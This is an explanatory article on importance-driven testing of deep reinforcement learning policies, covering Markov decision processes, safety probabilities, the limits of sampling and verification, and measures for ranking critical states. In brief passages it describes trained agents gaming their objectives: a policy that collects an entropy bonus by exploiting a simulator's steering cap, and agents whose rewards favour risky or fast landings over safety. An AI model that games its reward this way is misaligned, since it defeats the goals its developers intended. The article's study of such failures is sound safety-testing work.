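# Importance-Driven Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies

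## What is being tested, and why not everywhere?

Importance-driven testing checks agents trained by reinforcement learning. Such an agent makes a decision in every state it meets. In many states any choice would do, but in a few a wrong choice is disastrous. The method therefore ranks states by how much the decision there can change the outcome, and tests the agent in the highest-ranked states first. *Test Where Decisions Matter* (Pranger, Chockler and colleagues, November 2024) introduced a version that can also prove an agent safe, using an algorithm that computes the ranking from a mathematical description of the agent's surroundings.

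Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent by trial and error, without telling it the right action for each situation. The agent acts, usually in a simulator, and receives numerical rewards and penalties. A training algorithm then adjusts its behaviour so that it collects more reward. In *deep* RL, a neural network holds the learned behaviour. This behaviour is harder to check than an ordinary program, which a developer can read line by line, because the developer can tell almost nothing from the network's weights about what the agent will do in a given situation.

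### The robot and its policy

One of the agents that Pranger and colleagues tested is a simulated robot on a floor of seven by seven tiles. It has to reach a green goal tile without touching lava, and the tiles around the lava are slippery. A *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next. Here that is the robot's tile and the direction it faces, so there are 49 × 4 = 196 states. An *action* is something the robot can do in a state. The robot has seven actions, including moving forward, turning left, turning right and idling.

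A *Markov decision process* (MDP) describes this mathematically. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s, a, s′) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a probability for each possible starting state. On most of the floor, the robot moves as directed. On a slippery tile, an attempt to move forward succeeds with probability 3/9. Otherwise, the robot slides onto the tile directly to its left or right, with probability 1/9 each, or onto the tile diagonally ahead on either side, with probability 2/9 each.

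The *policy* is the trained agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. It is *deterministic* if it always picks the same action in the same state, and a *decision* is the action it picks in one particular state. Training needs a score by which to compare policies, and the usual one is the *return*, the sum of all rewards along a run, with later rewards counting for less:

$$\text{return} = R(s_0) + \gamma R(s_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2) + \dots$$

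Pranger and colleagues gave the robot a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into lava, and set the discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, to 0.95. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. The robot uses a deep Q-network, a standard design that learns to estimate action values, and takes the action with the highest estimate.

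A policy can earn a high return without being safe. For example, the robot might have a choice between a safe route of 14 moves and a short one of 8 moves that runs past the lava. The safe route earns 0.95¹⁴, about 0.49. The short route earns about 0.66 if the robot gets through, and about −0.77 if it slides into the lava on the fifth move. On these numbers, the short route has the higher expected return as long as the chance of ending in the lava is below about 12 per cent, so training would reward a policy for taking it. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which an agent that has learned to land a spaceship may hit the surface at high speed because its reward puts too much weight on landing fast.

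### Safety as a probability

The tester therefore needs a measure other than the return. A *safety property* is a condition on whole runs, such as never entering lava. On a slippery floor, even a good policy may sometimes violate the property, so the tester considers the probability that a run satisfies it. The *safety threshold*, written δ, is the lowest acceptable probability of satisfying the property from a state. Pranger and colleagues set δ to 1 for the robot, which allows no risk, and to 0.95 for a drone flying between buildings in gusty wind.

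An MDP alone does not settle this probability, since it depends on what the agent chooses to do. Adding a deterministic policy removes the choice. One action remains in each state, every next state has a definite probability, and what is left is a *Markov chain*, a system that moves from state to state by chance alone. In a Markov chain the probability of staying safe from each state is a definite number, and a computer can work it out step by step. Write p(s, n) for the probability of staying out of the lava for n more steps from state s, and π(s) for the policy's action there. Then p is 0 in the lava, p(s, 0) is 1 everywhere else, and for every other state

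$$p(s, n) = \sum_{s'} P(s, \pi(s), s')\; p(s', n-1).$$

Suppose the robot stands on a slippery tile with lava all along its right-hand side. If the policy moves it forward, two of the five possible landing tiles are lava, and the robot burns with probability 1/9 + 2/9 = 1/3. Its chance of staying safe from this state is then at most 2/3, whatever it does afterwards. If the policy turns it left instead, the robot doesn't slip, because only forward moves cause slipping. The lava is then behind the robot, so its next forward move can't land there.

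A tester wants to know p(s, n) for the policy at hand. Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, computed such a number for a neural policy that schedules repairs on three bridges over 20 years. The policy and the MDP together gave a Markov chain of 27,856 states, and the computation took 51 seconds. The probability that some bridge fails was 3.55 per cent, whereas the best possible policy would have achieved zero. The 3.55 per cent is exact for the model, but Gross constructed the deterioration rates artificially, so it does not describe any real bridge.

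### Queries, test runs and proofs

To build that chain, the software had to get the network's action in each state that it expanded. Getting a policy's action in one state, without running the policy further, is called a *query* and takes one evaluation of the network. A query returns an action, such as "forward", but not where that action leads, so queries are useful mainly to a tester who has a *model*, meaning an explicit MDP to compute with.

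A *test run* places the policy in a state and lets it act for a number of steps. A check, which software engineers call a test oracle, then determines whether the outcome was acceptable. In the spaceship example of Gross and colleagues, a test run might start at high altitude with little fuel, and the oracle checks whether the ship lands without crashing or running out. Testing this way requires a simulator but not knowledge of the transition probabilities. But each run takes many simulation steps and network evaluations. Most simulators also offer no ready way to choose a run's starting conditions, as Gross and colleagues point out.

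A test run also shows only one of the outcomes that could occur by chance. If the policy moves the robot forward beside the lava, and nothing goes wrong after that first move, a run ends well with probability 2/3. Three runs in a row end well with probability 8/27, or about 30 per cent, and a tester who saw them might mark the state as safe. One query would have exposed the bad decision, provided the tester had a model that gave the odds of slipping.

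*Testing* in the ordinary sense looks for failures, and *verification* proves that there are none. A single run into the lava shows that a policy with δ = 1 fails, but no number of clean runs proves that it is safe. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) reviews methods for systems that a tester can run but not look inside. It lists three tasks: finding a disturbance that makes the system fail, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Each is useful, but none proves that the system is safe.

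### Why checking everything is expensive

With 196 states, a tester can query the policy in all of them. But each variable that describes a state multiplies the number of possible states. Gross's bridge model has seven variables: the condition of each of three bridges on a scale of ten, the remaining budget (11 values), the year within the budget cycle (4), the year overall (21) and a yes-or-no flag. That makes 10 × 10 × 10 × 11 × 4 × 21 × 2, or about 1.8 million combinations. Many of these cannot occur, so the full MDP has 156,579 states and about 51 million transitions. A fourth bridge would multiply the combinations by ten and raise the number of joint repair actions from 64 to 256.

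The number of states grows in the same way in Pranger and colleagues' examples. Their drone has 25,517 states. Their largest case, the Atari game *Skiing*, has about 2.2 million, because each position on the slope counts once for every combination of eight ski angles and six speeds. The problem tends to be worse for real machines, because a sensor reading that can take any value in a range has no finite list of states until someone divides the range into intervals, and smaller intervals mean more states.

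Test runs avoid the need to list states, but many are needed when failures are rare. If a policy fails in a fraction p of runs, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n runs without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent. That value is about 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that were not observed in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30, but warns that observing no events does not show a treatment to be harmless.

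Three thousand clean runs rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 1,000. To rule out rates above 1 in a million, the tester needs three million clean runs, which would take one machine almost six years at a minute each. Fast simulators and computing clusters shorten this a good deal, but retraining changes the policy, so strictly speaking the count starts again.

The bound also assumes that the runs start from the same mix of states that the agent will meet in use, and it applies only to the average over that mix. If the robot reaches the bad tile beside the lava in one run out of 10,000, and its policy moves forward there, the overall failure rate is 1 in 30,000. A test of 3,000 runs will then miss the problem about nine times out of ten, even though the defect is just one wrong decision in one state. Lipkis and Agogino (2025), of NASA's Ames Research Center, describe hand-tuned random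 sampling as often the only practical way to assess advanced autonomous systems, but conclude that it cannot deal effectively with rare failures. They say it scales worst when states have many dimensions, several agents interact or runs are long.

### How far exact verification reaches

Since sampling cannot prove safety, researchers have tried to prove it from the network itself. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) reviews their progress. The most mature tools are *step-wise*, meaning they check one decision at a time. The user specifies a set of inputs, such as every lidar reading within sensor noise of "obstacle straight ahead", and an output that must not occur, such as "forward". The tool then either proves that the network never gives that output for those inputs or finds an input for which it does. Unlike a single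 query to the network, such a proof covers infinitely many inputs.

The problem is NP-hard for the usual kinds of network, so in practice the running time of exact methods can grow exponentially with network size. Mapping all the inputs that lead to an unsafe action is harder still. On VCAS, a small aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, Marzari and colleagues report that an exact method took 6,352 seconds. An approximate method called PREMAP found about 91 per cent of the unsafe region in 13 seconds, and a sampling-based method found about as much in 0.3 seconds with a small error. For the other benchmarks they compare, including balancing a pole on a cart and landing a simulated spacecraft, they give only approximate results. All of these benchmarks use small, fully connected networks. Exact methods tend to run out of memory on larger ones.

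Step-wise verification is also limited because the user must know beforehand which actions are unsafe in which states. This is easy right beside the lava, but it may not be three moves earlier, because whether a step is dangerous depends on what the policy does next. Marzari and colleagues note that a policy can pass a local check at every step and still fail as small errors accumulate. *Multi-step* verification accounts for this by analysing the policy and environment together, but then the number of states explodes again, and the field has no standard benchmarks for measuring progress.

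Newer kinds of policy are even harder to verify. A recurrent network remembers past inputs, so its decisions depend on the whole history and not just the current input. In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) sample the memory contents that arise when the policy runs, and they only estimate the violation rate, with a statistical error bound. Marzari and colleagues consider verification an open problem for Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, because the arithmetic inside these networks breaks an assumption on which many verifiers rely, and existing methods do not capture well how the networks use long histories.

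Building a Markov chain from a model, as Gross did, doesn't require analysing the inside of the network, because the tester only needs the actions it outputs. The approach requires a discrete model and a policy without memory, and the computation it takes depends far more on the number of states than on the size of the network. A few tens of thousands of states are manageable. Someone who faces two million, or who has no model and can only do a limited number of test runs, will leave most states unexamined. Choosing test states at random gives a tile in the middle of an empty floor the same chance of being tested as a tile at the edge of the lava, so the tester needs a better way to decide which states to test.

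## Why do some decisions matter more than others?

The robot's decisions matter more beside the lava than in the middle of an empty floor. Decisions differ in importance for several reasons, and each reason affects what a tester can learn from examining a state.

### Choices that make little difference

Often, several actions lead to equally good futures. If the goal is directly behind a robot, two left turns work as well as two right turns. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, use this idea to compare two ways of learning from an expert's recorded runs. They call a state non-critical if many actions there are nearly as good as the best one. They prove that when critical states are rare, an agent that also learns from the recorded rewards can have much better performance guarantees than one that only copies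 the expert.

A mistake also matters little if the agent can undo it in time. Suppose the robot turns left once where it should have gone straight. If it then turns back, it has made two extra moves, which on the safe route of 14 moves lowers the return from 0.49 to 0.44 and leaves the robot as safe as before. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), a method for finding faults in the runs of language-model agents, takes this into account by defining the critical error in a failed run as the earliest one that the agent hasn't repaired by the end.

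Deterministic policies are worse at undoing mistakes than this suggests, because they make the same decision whenever they return to the same state. If a robot turns left when it should go forward, and then turns back, it is in its original state and will turn left again, so it stays safe but never reaches the goal.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Moving forward beside the lava is different because, one time in three, the agent has no next decision in which to repair the damage. *AgentAtlas* (2026), on evaluating language-model agents, defines the critical step of a run as the first decision that introduces an unrecoverable error. That step can come well before anything visibly goes wrong. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) defines a safe state as one where at least one action keeps the agent in safe states, and a dead-end state as one that leads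 to failure within a limited number of steps.

A choice that is harmless early on can become irreversible near a deadline. For example, a car driving towards a wall at 20 metres per second needs 40 metres to stop if its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second. Once a second, the policy chooses whether to brake to a halt or coast.

| Distance to the wall | Brake now | Coast for one second, then brake |
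|---|---|---|
| 110 m | stops in time | stops in time |
| 90 m | stops in time | stops in time |
| 70 m | stops in time | stops in time |
| 50 m | stops in time | hits the wall |
| 30 m | hits the wall | hits the wall |

The policy can still safely wait to brake at 70 metres but not at 50, although it has the same two actions to choose from. Testing the policy at 50 metres shows whether it brakes in time, whereas testing it at 90 metres reveals very little.

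### When no action helps

At 30 metres the car will hit the wall whatever the policy does, so a failed test from there isn't evidence against the policy. The decision to blame for the crash therefore came earlier than the last one before impact. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) contrasts such dead ends with rescue states, from which some sequence of treatments still leads to a good outcome. *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (2026) excludes steps where nothing would have helped by searching failed runs for steps where a different action would have led to success.

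However, whether a state is lost depends on the safety property. The car hits the wall whether or not it brakes at 30 metres, but braking halves its impact speed from 20 to 10 metres per second. If the property allowed impacts below 12 metres per second, the decision at 30 metres would be critical.

Earlier decisions can also determine that a run succeeds. An experiment in *Divergent Paths* (2026) used AgentClinic, a benchmark in which language-model agents diagnose simulated patients. For each policy, the experimenters took 200 runs and resampled only the final diagnosis, ten times per run. The agent's earlier actions mostly, but not entirely, determined whether the diagnosis was correct.

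Finally, a decision can matter little because the outcome depends mostly on chance. Suppose gusts of wind are so strong that a drone crashes with probability 0.50 if it flies left around a building and 0.51 if it flies right. Flying left is only slightly safer. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a tester would need about 39,000 runs in each direction for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A tester with a model of the environment could compute the difference directly.

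### Critical for safety, routine for reward

The robot's choice between two routes in the first section shows that a decision can affect safety without affecting expected return. When the short route ends in the lava about 12 per cent of the time, both routes have the same expected return, so ranking decisions by expected return gives this choice no weight. But the probability of staying safe is 1 on the safe route and about 0.88 on the short one. With a safety threshold of 1, the choice determines whether the policy passes.

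The opposite happens with the robot that turns left and back again forever. Going forward instead would raise its return from 0 to 0.49 without making it any safer. A tester therefore has to choose a property before ranking the states, and a ranking made for one property may be useless for another.

### How many decisions matter?

These examples show that importance can be uneven, but not how uneven it is in practice. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARL*, which first appeared in December 2025, measured it for a language-model agent that answers questions by searching the web. The agent can run a search, open a page, read and summarise what it found, or answer. Shen and colleagues let it work on 70 questions from seven datasets, which gave 294 states. In each state they resampled the action from the agent's own policy, and from then on the agent always used its most probable continuation,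 so that only the one action varied. They defined the state's criticality as the standard deviation of the final reward:

$$C(s) = \operatorname{std}_{a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\big[R(\tau_{s,a'})\big]$$

Here τ_{s,a′} is the run that follows taking action a′ in state s, and R is its reward. If the reward is either 0 or 1, the standard deviation is at most 0.5, and it exceeds 0.4 when between 20 and 80 per cent of the resampled actions lead to success.

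Resampling hardly changed the reward in over half of the states. In around 10 per cent, or roughly 30 states, the standard deviation of the reward was above 0.4. States before searching or opening a page tended to be more critical than those before reading or answering, and the first few states of a run mattered more than later ones. But neither the type of action nor its position in the run was enough to identify the critical states.

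The result supports the idea that a few decisions matter much more than the rest, but only for one kind of agent on tasks that typically take about five actions. The 294 states are not independent, since several come from each question. A low value may mean that all the search terms were equally good, that the agent recovered from a bad one, or that it could not have answered the question anyway, and we can't tell which from the value alone.

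Shen and colleagues then used the concentration to train agents. Resampling takes a lot of compute, so they looked for a sign of criticality that takes less. They chose the entropy of the agent's actions, which is high when the agent spreads its probability over many options. Entropy tended to be higher in critical states, but there was plenty of overlap. The effect size they report implies that, when a critical state is paired with a non-critical one, the critical state has the higher entropy about 71 per cent of the time. In one comparison, training on the states selected this way used 72 per cent fewer actions for updates than the standard method and gave more accurate answers.

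Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, give a reason to be cautious about using uncertainty this way. They took 1,864 runs by two language-model agents and tried four kinds of correction after every step except the last, such as a critic's feedback or an action written by a stronger model. They then let the agent finish each run, which produced about 82,000 continuations. On their main benchmark, uncertainty predicted fairly well which runs would fail, but poorly where a correction would help. With one of the corrections, the best of 14 uncertainty signals had a median rank correlation of only 0.15 with the benefit across the steps of a failed run. Their signals did not include Shen and colleagues' entropy estimate, which requires sampling several actions at each step, so the two results don't contradict each other. The steps that mattered most also differed almost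 completely from one correction to another, so how much a decision matters depends on which alternatives the tester compares it with.

### Decision density

Pernot and Retault (2026), in *Drowning in Routine*, provide exact definitions. A state is *routine* under a policy if every action that the policy might take there leads to the same probability distribution of returns. Every other state is *critical*. For a coding agent, deciding which file to patch is likely to be critical, whereas it hardly matters whether the agent then runs all the tests or only the failing one. *Decision density* is the share of a run's decisions that fall in critical states:

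$$\rho = \frac{\text{expected number of critical states visited in a run}}{\text{number of decisions in a run}}$$

The definition compares whole distributions, so the choice between the robot's two routes would count as critical. Both routes average 0.49, but one gives 0.49 with certainty and the other is a gamble.

Pernot and Retault studied how much routine decisions hinder training. They built an artificial task, Diluted Doors, in which the agent has to choose the one correct door at each of several critical states. They could insert any number of routine states between the critical ones, and all paths in these routine states are equivalent by construction. With 50 routine states for each critical one, the density of critical states is 1/51. They compared a training method that gives every decision in a run the same credit with one that scores each decision separately.

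They first measured the signal-to-noise ratio, the size of the average training update relative to its random variation. The method with separate scores had a ratio 2.3 times as high as the method with shared credit at density 1, and 17.4 times as high at density 1/51. This advantage grew by a factor of 7.6, close to the √51 ≈ 7.1 that their theory predicts. The method with shared credit needed about twice as many training steps at density 1/51, but there was no clear difference at density 1.

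The experiment shows that routine decisions can hide the signal from critical ones, but it can't show how common critical decisions are, because Pernot and Retault chose their density. They ran no tests on real language-model agents and note that nobody has measured the density of critical decisions in such systems. A rough guess from Shen and colleagues' figures puts their search agent's density at about 0.1 if only standard deviations above 0.4 count as critical, though it could approach 0.5 if every noticeable effect counts.

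Neither measure can be applied directly to a deterministic policy, because both consider only the actions the policy might take, and a deterministic policy has just one in each state. Every state would then count as routine, even if the policy always drives the robot forward beside the lava. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method has a milder form of this problem and works poorly where an agent is confidently wrong. A tester needs to compare the policy's action with others it would never choose.

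### Probing states and critical frames

Before these measurements, researchers had found that a policy's actions in a handful of states could reveal a lot about how well it performs. In *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement by Learning to Identify Few But Crucial States* (2022), Faccio, Ramesh and colleagues trained a network to predict a policy's return from its actions in a small set of *probing states*. During training, they also adjusted the probing states to make the predictions as accurate as possible.

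They tried this on Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, using three of the five probing states the network had learned. They recorded what a near-optimal policy did in those three states and trained a new policy only on those recordings. The new policy achieved a return of 355, compared with 364 for the original. For Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, five states were enough for a return of 2,200, compared with the original's 2,450. Other tasks needed more states, such as Walker, a two-legged robot, which required at least 50 probing states before the main training method reached a return above 2,000.

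Probing states are informative about the return, but a wrong action there is not necessarily dangerous. The swimmer never comes close to one of its three probing states. That state is useful because it makes the new network choose suitable actions whenever the robot is far from the other two. Two of the five Hopper states are not valid in the simulator. Another looks critical, since the robot fails immediately if it does nothing there but survives longer after one good action.

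Three queries also can't replace a test because an existing policy could agree with all three good actions and still do something disastrous in another state, even though a new network trained on those actions happens to choose well in the other states.

Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos*, looked for critical states in videos of an agent, without access to its actions. They trained one network to predict the return from a video and another to hide as many frames as possible without making the prediction worse. The frames left visible are the critical ones. In a maze where the agent has to fetch a key, the second network gave an average score of 88 to the moments around opening the locked door, 78 to picking up the key and 54 to ordinary states.

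To check the method on the Atari game *Pong*, the researchers disturbed the agent's action in the 30 highest-ranked states of each recorded stretch of 200 states. The agent's win rate fell by 78 percentage points, or by 86 when they had trained the detector on recordings of several policies. On policies that the detector had not seen in training, disturbing 30 random states still lowered the win rate by 50 to 63 points. Choosing the states with the detector trained on several policies lowered it by 77 to 85 points, but using the one trained on a single policy lowered it by only 31 to 40, less than random choice did.

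A frame can also predict the result even if the agent can't change it at that point. Once the ball has passed the paddle, the point is lost, so keeping that frame helps a network predict returns.

### When most decisions matter

The damage from random disturbances in *Pong* suggests that in some tasks, importance is spread across many states. Diluted Doors at density 1 is an extreme case, because every decision is critical and one wrong door causes failure. If all states are equally important, testing the top tenth of a ranking covers a tenth of the total importance, the same as testing a random tenth.

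Ranking actions can also be difficult when a robot makes many decisions per second. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) proves that, if the environment changes smoothly, the effect of a single action on the return shrinks in proportion to the time step. *PhiBE-Q-Learning* (2026) explains this by treating the action as a short push, which has less time to work as the step gets shorter. The differences between actions then become so small that estimation errors can put the actions in the wrong order. One remedy, which *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces to earlier work, is to learn the differences after dividing them by the time step. This makes them easier to learn but doesn't concentrate the weight on fewer states.

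Hitting a wall is an abrupt change, so the car still has a critical moment. With one decision per second, the choice was critical anywhere between 40 and 60 metres from the wall. With 100 decisions per second, each decision to coast brings the car only 0.2 metres closer, so the choice is critical only between 40 and 40.2 metres, a range that a tester with imprecise estimates could easily miss. Comparing longer stretches of behaviour, such as coasting for a whole second, would restore the wider range, but the tester would no longer be examining single decisions.

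## What makes a state important?

To rank states, a tester needs a number for how much the choice of action matters in each one. Researchers have several formulas for this number, which can rank the same states differently.

Most of the formulas use the action value Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a in state s. A tester concerned with safety can replace the return with the probability of staying safe, and the formulas work the same way.

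### Best, worst and average actions

In 2013, Torrey and Taylor, in *Teaching on a Budget*, studied a trained agent that advises another agent as it learns, but can give advice only a limited number of times. The same amount of advice had different effects depending on when the teacher gave it. One way to spend the budget well is to give advice only in states where the best and worst actions differ a lot in value:

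$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

In *HIGHLIGHTS*, Amir and Amir (2018) used this formula to summarise an agent's behaviour for people. They ran each *Ms. Pac-Man* agent for 50 simulated games and kept five 40-step clips around the states with the largest gaps. People who watched these clips were better at picking the stronger of two agents than people who watched random clips or the first clips of a game.

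Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, compared the best action with a random one. They call a state critical if the following difference exceeds a threshold that the user chooses:

$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q(s,a)$$

Here |A| is the number of actions. Both formulas need a value for every action, whereas a query returns only the action the policy picks. A deep Q-network calculates these values anyway, but many other policies do not.

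### Entropy and spread

Huang and colleagues also proposed a measure that needs no action values, only the probability π(a|s) with which the policy picks each action. This is the entropy of the policy's choice:

$$H(s) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\log_2 \pi(a \mid s)$$

Huang and colleagues call a state critical if the policy's entropy there is low, meaning that the policy strongly prefers a few actions. This only works if training encourages the policy to act randomly elsewhere. Ordinary training can produce a policy that is nearly deterministic everywhere, which makes every state look critical. They therefore used maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent for acting randomly. The agent then favors particular actions only where they bring enough extra reward to outweigh the lost bonus.

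Even so, they found action values more reliable, because a policy can collect the bonus by exploiting quirks of the simulator. For example, if the simulator caps steering commands at a certain limit, the policy can vary its commands beyond that limit while always steering the same way. Its entropy is then high even if the steering matters.

The fourth measure is the spread of outcomes when the tester resamples the action. Shen and colleagues drew the actions from the agent's own policy, which tells a tester nothing about a deterministic policy. Drawing uniformly from all available actions avoids this problem. If Q̄(s) is the average action value in the state, the standard deviation is

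$$\sigma(s) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a \big(Q(s,a) - \bar Q(s)\big)^2}$$

A tester can estimate this from test runs without looking inside the agent, but needs several runs per action if chance affects the outcome. For example, the drone crashes with probability 0.50 if it flies left and 0.51 if it flies right. The two action values have a standard deviation of only 0.005, but with one run per action, the outcomes have a standard deviation of about 0.5, nearly all of it due to the wind.

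Shen and colleagues' critical states tended to have higher entropy, the opposite of what Huang and colleagues assumed. One reason is that the maximum-entropy agent acts randomly when its choice matters little, whereas the language-model agent spreads its probability when several options look plausible. Another is that Shen and colleagues' definition gives no weight to states where the agent always acts the same way. A tester therefore can't tell whether high entropy is a good or bad sign without knowing how the developers trained the agent.

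### Three states compared

Suppose a state offers four actions, and each either succeeds for certain (1) or fails for certain (0). The table compares three such states.

| Measure | (1, 1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Best minus average | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Standard deviation, uniform resampling | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Entropy in bits (low means critical) | 1.58 | 0 | 2 |

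The entropies are calculated for an ideal maximum-entropy policy, which divides its probability equally among the best actions. All four measures rank (0, 0, 0, 0) as the least important state because no decision there can change the outcome, even though it is the only state where failure is certain.

The measures rank the other two states differently. Best minus average and entropy put (1, 0, 0, 0) above (1, 1, 1, 0) because a random action is more likely to fail in the first. Best minus worst and the standard deviation rank the two equally. But a trained policy doesn't choose actions at random, and it may have learned to take the one bad action in (1, 1, 1, 0).

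The robot beside the lava has the same problem. Moving forward keeps it out of the lava with probability 2/3 at best, while each of its other six actions is safe. Best minus worst is 1/3, but best minus average is only 1/21, because the six safe actions raise the average. If the robot could only move forward, turn left and turn right, best minus average would be 1/9, more than twice as large, even though the lava would be just as dangerous.

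Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, show a weakness of measuring importance by the spread of rewards. In their example, one state has a single action that earns 100 and 20 that earn −100. Another has 21 actions with rewards evenly spaced from −100 to 100. Choosing at random loses more reward on average in the first state, where the best reward exceeds the average by about 190, compared with 100 in the second. But the standard deviation is higher in the second state, at 61 compared with 43, because its rewards are spread across the whole range.

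Scoring states by best minus worst is the most cautious choice for a tester. The policy might take the worse action in any state, and if the values are correct, this measure gives a high score to every state where one action is much worse than another. But a single absurd action can ruin the ranking. If the robot had a self-destruct button, the gap in safety would be 1 on every tile outside the lava. Amir and Amir also acknowledge that the measure is sensitive to the number of possible actions.

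### What happens after the action

The value of an action also depends on what the agent does next. *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space* (2025) is one of many works that distinguish two versions. Q^π(s, a) is the usual action value, which assumes that the agent follows its own policy π after action a. Q*(s, a) assumes that it makes the best possible choices instead:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \max_{\pi} Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

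The two gaps are equal for a perfect policy but can differ greatly for a flawed one. Suppose action a leads to a state where the agent can still be saved but this policy fails, while action b leads to safety. Both actions succeed under the best continuation, so the gap is 0. Under the policy's own continuation, only b succeeds, so the gap is 1.

The car that can brake or coast as it approaches a wall is an example. Suppose its policy never brakes.

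| Distance to the wall | Gap under best continuation | Gap under the policy's own continuation |
|---|---|---|
| 110 m | 0 | 1 |
| 90 m | 0 | 1 |
| 70 m | 0 | 1 |
| 50 m | 1 | 1 |
| 30 m | 0 | 0 |

Under the best continuation, only the state at 50 metres is important, because it is the last point in the table where braking prevents the crash. Under the policy's own continuation, every earlier state is important too, because the policy never brakes and a single decision to brake in any of those states would have prevented the crash. The second result helps someone who wants to know when to take control, but it doesn't show the tester which decision made the crash unavoidable.

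Important decisions can also look unimportant under the policy's own continuation. If a drone's policy crashes on every landing, the flight ends in a crash whether the drone flies into a building or around it, so the gap is 0. Under the best continuation, the gap is 1. If the developers fixed the landing, the decision at the building would become important under the policy's own continuation too.

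The best continuation also doesn't depend on the policy, so a tester can rank the states before making any queries. Grushin and colleagues rejected a definition based on an optimal policy as impractical because finding one can be intractable. Finding one is feasible when the model is of manageable size. Pranger and colleagues compute the gap between the best and worst actions this way, using the probability of staying safe.

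The notation does not always show which version a researcher means. Huang and colleagues write Q^π, but their formula assumes the best action at every later step, so it is Q*.

### Dangers the agent doesn't recognise

In practice, the action values often come from the agent's own network, and they may be wrong in the states where the policy makes mistakes. Suppose the robot's network estimates the value of moving forward beside the lava at 0.60, and the values of all other actions between 0.58 and 0.60. The robot moves forward, which is the mistake the tester is looking for. But the gap is only 0.02, so the state ranks near the bottom. With a realistic estimate for moving forward, the gap would have been large, but the robot would not have moved forward.

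Grushin and colleagues checked such measures against simulations in which they replaced the agent's actions with random ones. One agent won *Pong* by an average of more than 20 points out of a possible 21, yet its network appeared to underestimate how critical some situations were. They also point out that the action an agent rates worst may not be bad, so comparing the agent's action with it can understate the danger.

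The agent's own estimates are still better than nothing. In the shooting game *Beamrider*, Grushin and colleagues looked at the moment just before the agent was destroyed in each of 100 games. The gap at that moment was among the largest 5 per cent of all gaps in 47 per cent of cases for one agent and 22 per cent for another. If the gap were unrelated to these losses, both figures would be about 5 per cent. But a tester who examined only the top 5 per cent would have missed more than half of these moments for the first agent and more than three quarters for the second. Some of the misses may be harmless, since the decision that led to the loss could have come earlier.

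### Can people spot what is missing?

Huang and colleagues wanted people to find the gaps in a policy's list of critical states. For instance, someone who sees that a self-driving car doesn't treat a red light as critical could refuse to ride in it or be ready to take over.

They first tested how people respond to errors in such a list, using *Pong* and 72 participants in six groups. Five groups saw hand-picked states presented as the policy's critical states, and the sixth read only that the policy wins 95 per cent of the time. One list was correct, and each of the others contained one error, such as a wrong action or a missing critical state. The wrong action significantly reduced people's trust in the policy, but the missing state did not. Participants who saw a list with a missing or unnecessary state took control slightly more often, but the difference was not statistically significant.

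The main study used two policies that steer a car through simulated highway traffic. Huang and colleagues trained the better one for 10,000 iterations and the worse one for 3,000. The policies crashed at similar rates, once per 700 steps and once per 640, but the worse policy failed in a few simple situations that the better one handled. To choose which states to show people, the researchers took the 1,000 most critical states from 10,000 steps of each policy, sorted them into ten groups by similarity, and picked the most critical state from each group.

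Each of 60 participants learned about both policies from either the critical states, a one-minute run or random states. They then rated how likely they would be to take control in various traffic situations. Those who had seen the critical states were significantly more likely to take control from the worse policy than from the better one. In the other two groups, the difference was not significant. Trust ratings also favored showing critical states, but that advantage was not statistically significant.

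The study suggests that seeing critical states helps people decide when to intervene, at least in a task they understand. Two of the states that the worse policy treated as critical weren't, which a driver can recognise as a sign of a bad policy. Testing software that follows the policy's ranking cannot detect this, so it would waste tests on these states and miss others. It needs estimates of importance from another source, such as simulated runs or a model.

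### Giving more weight to states near the goal

Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, modified the gap between the best and worst actions by multiplying it by a second factor, which they call the "radical term":

$$I(s,a) = \Big(\max_{a'} Q(s,a') - \min_{a'} Q(s,a')\Big) \times r(s,a)$$

Clifford and colleagues tried several versions of r, including the policy's confidence and how much better the chosen action is than the average one. The version that worked best was |V(s)/V(s_final)|, where V(s) is the expected return from state s and s_final is the goal state. This gives more weight to states where the agent is close to success. They then ranked whole runs by their average score.

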